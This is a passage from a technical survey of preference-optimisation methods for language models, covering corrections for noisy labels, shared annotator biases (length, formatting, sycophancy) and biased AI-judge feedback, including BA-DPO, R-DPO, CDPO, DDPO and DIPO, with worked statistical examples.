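| rDPO | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 |

The gap between UDPO and plain DPO is large, but the differences among the best three methods on the Llama model are small given that the choice of test prompts alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point. On summaries with 40% of the labels flipped, Dr.DPO won 82.9% of comparisons and UDPO won 77.2%.

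It is less clear that flip correction explains the gains. On the Llama model's summaries with no added flips, IPO, which has no such correction, reached 86.5%, compared with 86.3% for UDPO and 72.2% for DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to errors already in the data, but overfitting during the three passes over the data could also cause it.

Win rates also don't test whether a method recovers the preference distribution. If judges prefer A by 70 to 30, a policy that always answers A will usually beat one that answers A 70% of the time. Such a measure favours UDPO, because Wang and colleagues only tried values of $a$ that correspond to flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, even when they had reversed no labels.

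UDPO's advantage over DPO holds up in the other tests. On UltraFeedback, UDPO raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 56.3% to 60.6% for a Qwen model of the same size. When flips were more likely between responses with similar scores, and averaged 40%, UDPO won 68.0% and DPO 56.4%. Three people judged answers to 100 prompts from the HH test with 40% flips. Compared with the fine-tuned model's answers, they preferred UDPO's 67.6% of the time and DPO's 62.6% of the time. The gap was wider with GPT-5 as the judge, at 71.0% for UDPO and 62.0% for DPO.

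Dr.DPO's lead, by contrast, nearly vanished on UltraFeedback, at 65.8% and 56.5%. Cho and colleagues found much the same when they trained models for one pass over that dataset, with no added flips, and compared each method directly with DPO. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Dr.DPO beat DPO in 47% to 51% of comparisons, depending on the model. ROPO won about 60% on two of the three models and 51% on the smallest. Across their 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% against DPO, and the next-best method averaged 55.5%.

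## Correcting for biases that annotators share

Random flips pull a recorded preference towards an even split. A bias that annotators share instead adds a preference unrelated to quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is much longer and every annotator favours it by 1 in log-odds. The longer answer gets 73% of the votes, and DPO learns a reward difference of 1 in its favour.

Collecting more labels only makes this estimate more precise. Hiring more annotators would help if half preferred long answers and half preferred short ones, because their votes would average 50%, but a bias they all share does not average out. Correcting for random flips makes the estimate worse, raising the share from 73% to 79% if the assumed flip rate is 10%. DPO models any regularity in the votes as reward, so the policy learns to write longer answers, and a small $\beta$ magnifies this preference.

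### Length, formatting and agreement in human labels

MultiPref is a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators judged 10,461 pairs of responses. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) examines the pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response won 73% of those judgments. Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat responses without it at about the same odds, 2.7 to 1. Both figures overstate the bias if longer or better-organised answers are sometimes really better.

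DPO can turn a small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses into a large change in the length of a model's answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's HH dataset. In a dataset of forum summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on these data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the datasets.

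The evidence is more mixed for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used a language model to rate how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets. In HH, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries.

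Much of this preference is for agreeing with users who are right. In HH and Chatbot Arena, the gap was above 14 points when the user's factual claim was correct. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the misconception expressed in the prompt. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

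### Corrections built for length

R-DPO, from Park and colleagues, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the second-stage objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\Delta$ is again the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. If $\alpha = 0.005$ and the chosen response is 200 tokens longer, the loss attributes 1 unit of log-odds to length, and the policy has to explain only the rest of the vote.

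With a small $\beta$, some R-DPO policies wrote answers as short as those from DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, were nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. However, the developer has to choose $\alpha$ rather than estimate it from the votes.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute length bias to DPO's loss as well as to the labels. DPO's implicit reward sums one term per token. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 2 for a 200-token response and by about 1 for a 100-token one. They argue that DPO therefore overrates long chosen responses and underrates short ones. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. *Length Desensitization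 in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also finds that the loss is sensitive to length, and reports answers 10–40% shorter with its own correction.

The sum is correctly derived, and a fully flexible policy trained on unlimited data would reproduce the votes regardless of the responses' lengths. If the loss adds a length bias of its own, that bias comes from how a real network learns from limited data. Removing it would still leave the annotators' bias in the labels.

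### One bias parameter per annotator

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) estimates the size of the bias from the votes and works for any attribute that the developer declares. Let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and let $b_k$ be annotator $k$'s bias towards it. Ferrara and colleagues assume that annotator $k$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with a perceived reward of $r(x,y) + b_k\,a(x,y)$. The extra term does not affect $Z(x)$, which cancels as before, and the loss becomes

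$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + b_k\,(a_w - a_l)\big)\big],$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the attribute values of the chosen and rejected responses. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together, and the developer then discards the biases and deploys the policy. If every $b_k$ is zero, the loss is the DPO loss. R-DPO has the same form, with token count as the attribute and a fixed $\alpha$ in place of $b_k$.

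The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and BA-DPO replaces this weight with $\sigma(-\Delta - b_k(a_w - a_l))$. Suppose $\Delta = 0$ and $b_k = 1$. If only the winner has the attribute that the bias favours, the pair gets a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the win. If only the loser has it, the weight is 0.73. If both responses have it or neither does, the weight is 0.5, as in DPO. In the opening example, 73 votes with a weight of 0.27 balance 27 votes with a weight of 0.73, so the policy does not move towards longer answers.

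If a dataset does not record who cast each vote, a pooled version of the model uses a single bias for everyone. If the dataset does identify the voters, each $b_k$ can be the sum of a shared mean and a personal deviation. With several attributes, each attribute has its own set of parameters.

### What the votes cannot determine

Suppose two annotators compare many pairs of answers that are identical except that one is signed with a woman's first name and the other with a man's. The first annotator chooses the answer with the woman's name 88% of the time and the second 50% of the time. On these pairs, an annotator's log-odds are the reward for a woman's name plus the annotator's bias, so this sum must be 2 for the first annotator and 0 for the second. Many combinations of reward and biases give these sums. The last column of the table assumes $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that uses both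 kinds of name equally often.

| Reward for a woman's name | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Policy's use of women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 88% |

All three rows predict the same votes. In the first, names don't affect quality and the first annotator is biased. In the last, a woman's name makes the answer better and the second annotator fails to give it credit. The votes show only that the annotators' biases differ by 2.

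Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any number of annotators and any reward function. Two annotators are linked if they both judged a pair in which only one response has the attribute. If a chain of these links connects everyone, unlimited votes determine every difference between the annotators' biases. They never determine the common level, because adding any amount $c$ to the reward for the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every bias leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

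The developer therefore has to set the level on other grounds. They can keep the attribute as common as it is in the reference policy, which treats the whole shared preference as bias, or set a target rate, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Both are normative choices. Alternatively, they can use outside evidence, such as votes from a few annotators known to be unbiased, whose $b_k$ would be zero.

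BA-DPO keeps the reference's rate by default. Training starts from the reference policy with every bias parameter at zero, and most of the shared preference then goes into the bias parameters. The loss would be just as low if the policy learned the preference instead, so the result depends on how fast the bias parameters learn compared with the policy. In a test described below, on a corpus with planted biases, BA-DPO removed 93% of DPO's shift for one attribute and 84% for another. Quadrupling the policy's learning rate reduced these shares to 72% and 55%.

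Speed also explains why a separate free parameter for each annotator works badly. Each parameter changes only when its annotator's votes come up, so their average moves slowly. On MultiPref, this version removed only 17% of the lengthening that DPO caused, and assigning votes to annotators at random gave almost the same result. The starting value seems to matter less, since the pooled bias for length settled at 0.77–0.81 when it started at zero and at 0.84 when it started at 0.99.

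For a target rate $t$, the required shift in reward is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right],$$

where $p$ is the policy's current rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving a policy from 97% women's names to 50% takes a shift of about −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on a policy that DPO had already biased. They trained it on its own answers with the names swapped, using a fixed offset and no votes. The calculated offset took it only part of the way, but after calibration it used the favoured names about half the time.

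### Planted biases

To test BA-DPO where the true biases are known, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Each first name signalled both gender and race and came from lists used in research on discrimination. Four of sixty simulated annotators voted on each pair, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards women's names and towards names associated with Black Americans. The reference policy used each kind of name about equally often, so any imbalance had to come from preference training.

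On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.498 to 0.964. Pooled BA-DPO raised it to only 0.549, removing 89% of the shift. For the race-coded attribute, DPO raised the probability from 0.517 to 0.991, and pooled BA-DPO raised it to 0.608. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BA-DPO removed 93–95% of both shifts. A reward model gave BA-DPO and DPO answers about equal scores when the signatures were left out, and BA-DPO kept the policy closer to the reference.

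The smaller model kept more of the race-coded bias because the annotators disagreed about it. A third of them leaned the other way, and their votes partly cancelled the others'. On pairs that differed only in this attribute, the pooled votes favoured one side by 0.70 in log-odds, although the average bias was 1.13. The gap described earlier between a pooled vote and an average reward therefore also affects the estimate of the bias.

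Estimating a deviation for each annotator hardly changed the policy, which never receives the annotator's identity. However, the estimated deviations had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases and predicted held-out votes about as accurately as those biases did. A developer could use the estimates to find unusual annotators while still collecting data.

Methods designed for disagreement between groups of annotators did much less, because every group had these biases. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, removed only 4–18% of the shifts. EM-DPO, which searches for types of annotator, left the probability of a woman's name at 0.923.

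This test favours BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators voted according to the model that BA-DPO assumes. In a single run that declared only gender, as if the developer had overlooked race, the race-coded probability stayed at 0.986 and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the gender shift. The policy increasingly used names that were both female and associated with Black Americans, so the uncorrected racial preference also made female names more likely.

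### Real annotators and the held-out gap

Nobody knows the true biases in MultiPref, and no response length is obviously correct, so token counts don't show whether a correction removed too little or too much. Ferrara and colleagues instead use the held-out gap. On judgments kept out of training, they measure how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher. The held-out gap is this accuracy on pairs that differ in the attribute minus the accuracy on pairs that do not. A policy that has learned the annotators' bias predicts their votes better on pairs where that bias affects the votes, so its gap is positive.

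The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the held-out gap in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, mean and deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO ($\alpha = 0.005$) | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
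| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening and most of the gap on the smaller model. On the larger model, it removed half to two thirds of the gap. SamPO narrowed the gap somewhat but made the smaller model's answers even longer than DPO did, which suggests that most of the problem here was in the labels. Group-DRO had almost no effect.

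An unbiased policy can have a slightly negative gap, so Ferrara and colleagues' interpretation of R-DPO's negative gap as overcorrection needs some care. Suppose one response is better by 1 in log-odds and the annotators' bias is also 1. An unbiased policy predicts 73% of votes when the attribute is the same in both responses. When the attribute differs, the policy predicts 88% if the bias favours the better response and 50% if it favours the worse one, an average of 69%. The gap is therefore −4 points. In the experiment that forced equal use of names, the gap at parity was about −5 points.

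But R-DPO seems to have overcorrected on MultiPref. In a separate run with the same $\alpha$, its implicit reward agreed with only 46.9% of the held-out votes on pairs that differed in length. That is worse than guessing, which a policy indifferent to length should at least match. With $\alpha = 0.02$ the overcorrection was clear, as answers shrank to 138 tokens and agreement on these pairs fell to 28.7%. The same run raised the share of answers with Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO, so the penalty had shifted the policy from length to another attribute that annotators like.

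When the developers declared formatting instead of length, DPO barely changed how often the smaller model used Markdown, but the held-out gap was 6.6 points. BA-DPO reduced the gap to less than half a point. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO halved a gap of similar size.

MultiPref is the only corpus with real annotators in these experiments, and length and Markdown are both surface features that a short program can detect. It is also hard to tell whether removing the extra length made answers worse. On the larger model, the reward model used as judge ranked all the methods in order of answer length, so its lower score for BA-DPO may reflect only a bias towards long answers. Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the responses that most annotators had chosen, so its answer length of 289 tokens may already include some of the bias, and BA-DPO's default would preserve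 that part.

### Adjusting for recorded context

Some biases come from the setting in which people gave their judgments. In HH, for example, the separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness affected both the prompts that annotators wrote and the answers they chose. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose to remove its influence with a standard tool of causal inference, backdoor adjustment:

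$$p_{\text{adj}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u p(u)\,p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u),$$

where $u$ is the recorded context. Suppose a refusal wins 90% of votes under the harmlessness instructions and 20% under the helpfulness ones, and that 90% of the votes on this prompt come from the first group. The raw share is 83%. Giving the two sets of instructions equal weight makes it 55%.

CDPO adds a description of the context to the prompt and averages the loss over several contexts. But in the published algorithm, each label enters the loss with every sampled context, including contexts in which it was not collected. A flexible model trained this way on enough data would learn the unadjusted figure, 83%, under both sets of instructions. A correct adjustment would have to train the model on each label only with the context in which it was collected.

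CDPO still did better than DPO at predicting held-out preferences. On a dataset of Reddit votes, where the context was the forum, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5% for the smallest and largest of three models. Gains on HH were 0.8 to 2.7 points. Win rates changed by −0.7 to +2.2 points. These gains may come from something other than the adjustment, such as the more varied prompts.

Le and colleagues also assume that the data record every confounder. Even if that is true, the adjustment cannot remove a bias that is the same in every context. If annotators give the longer answer 73% of the votes under both sets of instructions, the adjusted share is also 73%.

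### Agreement with false claims

Agreement with the user is harder to correct for than length, because whether it is a fault depends on the user's claim. Shapira and colleagues analyse prompts in which the user states or implies something false. They pair each response that agrees with the user with each one that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If Bradley–Terry holds, agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even when the agreeing response wins most comparisons. For example, if an agreeing response gets 60% of the votes against each of three corrections but only 5% against a fourth, the average is −0.43.

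They propose penalising agreement with false claims just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than it is in the reference policy. Suppose the reference agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, the learned reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher than for correcting, and $\beta = 0.5$. Training without the penalty raises the rate to 54%, and a penalty of 0.5 keeps it at 30%. They prove that, among all policies that do not increase agreement, the penalised one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Any sycophancy already in the reference remains, as it does with BA-DPO's default.

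They checked how often the penalty would be needed, but did not train a model with it. For each question where the user made a false suggestion, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

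The penalty needs a detector for agreement and a way to recognise false claims, and the model may learn to exploit errors in either. A developer who declared agreement as a BA-DPO attribute would face the same problem. The bias parameter would also absorb annotators' preference for responses that agree with correct claims, which accounts for much of the preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Declaring only agreement with false claims avoids this, but someone must then judge which claims in the training data are false.

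## Using labels from an AI judge

The corrections described so far start from human labels. For Apertus 1.5 and many other models, a language model judged the responses instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model used a written list of principles to label preferences for harmlessness, and to Lee and colleagues (2023), who found AI feedback competitive with human feedback in some settings.

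A developer may want to estimate the AI judge's own preference distribution, $\hat g$. For example, the developer might write a set of principles and want a smaller model to answer as a larger one would when applying them. In this case, more AI labels bring the estimate closer to $\hat g$. The developer has to keep the judge's version, instructions and sampling temperature constant, because changing any of them can change $\hat g$.

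More often, the developer wants the human distribution $g$ and uses the AI judge because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Extra AI labels reduce the sampling error but not the gap between $\hat g$ and $g$. In the earlier example, this was the gap between the AI judge picking A in 90% of draws and people picking it in 80%.

Overall agreement with people doesn't reveal such a gap. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and each matched the expert label in 79–85% of the comparisons where the expert had a preference. A judge that disagrees with people on 20 pairs in 100 might favour the longer answer in all 20, or in only 10. For this reason, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy can hide its biases. In its comparison, three judges favoured longer responses and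 a fourth did not.

### Position bias and repeated judgements

Position bias is a preference for whichever response comes first, or second, in the judge's prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two responses and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two older judges, and at most 6 for five language models from 2026.

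Some AI judges still show position bias. Among the judges Norman and colleagues tested, the rate of choosing the first response differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. The bias can also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from 50% in that test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. In 908 cases where swapping the order changed the winner, the model chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first summary in both orders once.

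Using cheaper judges may also bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight had this bias despite instructions to ignore the order. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for labelling large datasets.

The effect of position bias on training depends on how the developer orders the responses. Suppose an AI judge would prefer A to B 80% of the time if order did not matter, and that being first adds 1 to a response's log-odds. The judge then prefers A 92% of the time when A comes first and 60% when B does. If A always comes first, perhaps because the developer lists the new model's response before the old one's, the recorded share is 92%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its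 own tests, which always put the reference answer first. If the order is random, the recorded share is 76%, so position bias moves preferences closer to an even split, much as random flips do.

Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities also gives 76%. This removes the advantage either response gets from its position, but the estimated preference is still too weak. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the original 80% if position adds a constant to the log-odds, but this requires a judge that reports probabilities.

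Many developers instead keep only the pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), for example, kept 307 of 382 pairs and used most of them to train a small model with DPO. If the two verdicts are independent draws, A wins both with probability $0.92 \times 0.60$, or 55%, and B wins both with probability 3%, so A wins 94% of the retained pairs. The filter cancels the effect of position exactly but doubles the log-odds, from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 16$, so the developer would need to double $\beta$ to get the intended policy.

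Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that swapping the order of the answers can also discard useful verdicts. When five judges declared a tie whenever their verdicts in the two orders disagreed, their accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11 points on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better. In training, the developer would drop those pairs, which would leave fewer labels but not add wrong ones.

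Repeating the same prompt and averaging the verdicts removes random variation in a judge's answers but not its position bias. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias (19 points), even though it gave almost identical verdicts when the prompt was repeated (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect).

Such a consistent judge is also a poor source of vote shares for a developer who wants them. On a pair that divides people 80 to 20, it chooses the same response nearly every time, so its labels look like a unanimous vote. A judge that reports probabilities could supply a fractional label, such as 0.8 of a vote for A, but its probabilities may be wrong. On pairs from public preference datasets, one of the typed decision models was 90% confident on average but agreed with the dataset's label 67% of the time.

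### Biases that remain after swapping

A judge that prefers long answers will favour them in either position, so swapping the order of the answers does not remove this verbosity bias. Measurements of the bias differ even in its direction. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is surprisingly small, because if longer answers tend to be more complete, even an unbiased judge should favour them a little. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

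Soumik tested AI judges on only 50 pairs in which the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one. The padded answer's share of verdicts exceeded the original's by 44 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 40 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell short by 4 with GPT-4o and 12 with Claude Sonnet 4. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language models penalised padding, even when it was added to the better answer. A developer who switches judges could therefore go from training a wordy model to training a terse one.

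Soumik measured a larger bias towards Markdown formatting. When both answers had the same content, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version much more often than the plain prose version. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise figure, but developers need this comparison with human choices because people's own preference for formatting is part of the distribution they are trying to estimate.

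Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges rated their own answers with how other judges rated them, and found differences from −38% to +90%. A positive difference can be partly legitimate, because a strong model may write better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the extra probability that a judge prefers its own inferior answer to a similarly inferior one from another model of comparable ability. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places after adjustment for position. These differences did not follow the quality of the judges' own answers.

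Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses written by itself or a close relative. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found a preference for models from the same family. In preference training, this bias matters most when the two responses come from different models. If the policy being trained wrote both, authorship gives the judge no reason to prefer either one. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it, so a model that labels its own responses might reinforce its existing habits.

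### Measuring the gap on pairs labelled by both

A developer who has some human labels can measure the gap between the AI judge and people. Suppose the judge favours the longer answer in 70% of 1,000 pairs. The judge and a person then both label another 100 pairs from the same source, and the judge favours the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than the person does. Subtracting this gap from 70% gives an estimate that people would favour the longer answer in 55% of the 1,000 pairs.

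The estimate is unbiased if the 100 pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs, whatever the judge's biases are. It isn't necessarily precise. Suppose the two labels differ on 25 of the 100 pairs. In 20 of them the judge picks the longer answer and the person the shorter one, and in 5 it is the other way round. Scoring these as $+1$ and $-1$, and agreement as 0, gives a mean of 0.15 and a variance of $0.25 - 0.15^2 = 0.2275$. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

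$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000} + \frac{0.2275}{100}} = 0.050,$$

or 5.0 points. If the developer had ignored the AI judge and used only the 100 human labels, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/100}$, which is also 5.0 points. The 1,000 AI labels have contributed nothing. A million of them would reduce the error only to 4.8 points, because nearly all of it comes from measuring the gap.

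The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), whose later version, PPI++, tunes how much the predictions contribute. Let $\bar z$ be the human share on the 100 pairs, $\bar a$ the AI share on the same pairs and $\bar A$ the AI share on the other 1,000. The estimate is

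$$\bar z + \lambda(\bar A - \bar a).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so the developer can choose the value that gives the lowest variance. In the example, that value is $\lambda \approx 0.5$, which lowers the standard error to 4.4 points.

The table shows how the error depends on agreement when people favour the longer answer in 55% of pairs. The first two columns give the number of disagreements among the 100 pairs. The first row is for an AI judge whose labels are the human labels with 40% flipped at random.

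| AI longer, person shorter | AI shorter, person longer | AI share | Error, full correction | Error, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22 | 51% | 6.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 70% | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 15 | 0 | 70% | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 1 | 58% | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 0 | 0 | 55% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The second and third rows have the same 15-point gap but different errors. A predictably biased judge is easier to correct than one that also disagrees with people at random. In the first row, the judge's average is only 4 points off, yet the full correction does worse than ignoring the judge.

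Norman and colleagues' judges disagreed with experts on 15–21% of pairs, a rate between those in the second and third rows. At the best $\lambda$, these rows have the precision of about 130 and 190 human labels. With this level of agreement, adding 1,000 AI labels to 100 human labels improves precision as much as adding perhaps 30 to 90 human labels.

### DDPO

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Its method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), uses $N$ pairs labelled only by the AI judge and $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and people. Let $\ell_i(z)$ be the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $z$, and let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ be the human and AI labels. The loss is

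$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI only}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{both}} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss on AI labels. The second estimates how much that loss differs from the loss human labels would have given. If all weights $w_j$ equal 1 and the two sets of pairs come from the same source, the AI terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on human labels.

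DDPO reproduces the worked example when the policy's only adjustable quantity is its preference for longer answers. The AI-only pairs put a weight of 0.70 on the longer answer and the correction subtracts 0.15, so the loss is smallest when the policy's implicit reward gives the longer answer a 55% chance of winning.

The weights are needed when different models wrote the responses in the two sets. Suppose the human labels come from an older public dataset. If $\mu_{\text{AI}}$ and $\mu_{\text{H}}$ are the policies that generated the responses for the AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, then

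$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

These density ratios have the same drawbacks as the importance weights used for coverage. They also adjust only for the responses, so both sets still need a similar mix of prompts. A gap measured on summaries may be a poor estimate of the judge's bias on medical questions.

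The correction can make training unstable. It is zero on pairs where the AI judge and the person agree. Suppose instead that the judge picks A and the person picks B, and let $d$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. Then $\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z) = -d$, so the correction adds $w\,d/n$ to the loss. A flexible network can lower the loss without limit by making $d$ ever more negative on that one pair. rDPO's reweighting for random label flips has the same weakness.

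Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use nearly the same loss for image generators, and their analysis shows how strong this effect can be. Averaging the AI loss over all the pairs turns the correction into an adjusted label for each human-labelled pair:

$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - \hat z).$$

With 100 human-labelled pairs and 1,000 others, the multiplier is 11. If the judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the adjusted label is −10, outside the range from 0 to 1. Pham and colleagues present this as an amplified correction that also moves similar pairs in the right direction. They note that when the AI labels are useless, the loss reduces in the limit to the one on human labels. With finite data, such labels still add noise, as the first row of the table shows.

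The theory for DDPO avoids runaway rewards by assuming that the rewards and weights are bounded and that the policy class is not too complex. It also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The trained policy's average reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right],$$

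where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. More AI labels reduce only the first term. Closer agreement reduces the other two.

As with the published noise rates, some of this disagreement may not be error. A judge that draws its labels from exactly the human distribution has no bias, but on a pair that splits people 80 to 20, it disagrees with a randomly chosen person 32% of the time. Using the judge's probability instead of a sampled label would halve the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the person's, from 0.32 to 0.16. Averaging repeated judgements of the same pair approximates that probability.

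### DIPO

The same paper proposes debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO) for developers who don't want to assume the Bradley–Terry model. DIPO builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims to maximise the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, minus the KL penalty. This is a vote-share target and needs no reward model.

During training, DIPO samples one response from the current policy and two from the reference policy for each prompt. The AI judge compares the policy's response with each of the others, and the average of its probabilities is a first estimate. DIPO then subtracts the judge's bias as measured on human-labelled pairs:

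$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(\hat z_j - z_j)\left[\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_1)\,\mu_{\text{H}}(y_2)} - \frac{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_1)\,\mu_{\text{H}}(y_2)}\right],$$

with the prompt left implicit. The weights make each human-labelled pair count according to how likely the current policy and the reference are to produce it. The second ratio covers the case where the two responses swap roles.

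DIPO is a doubly robust estimator that uses the AI judge as its preference model, so its bias depends on the product of the weight error and the judge's error. DDPO's bound instead multiplies the weight error by the square root of the disagreement rate, which stays above zero when people disagree.

The paper also proves that DIPO achieves the lowest possible variance when AI labels greatly outnumber human ones. The proof assumes the judge's probabilities converge to human probabilities as the data grow. A judge with a permanent preference for Markdown violates this assumption, so the guarantee of lowest variance no longer applies, although the correction still removes the judge's bias if the weights are right.

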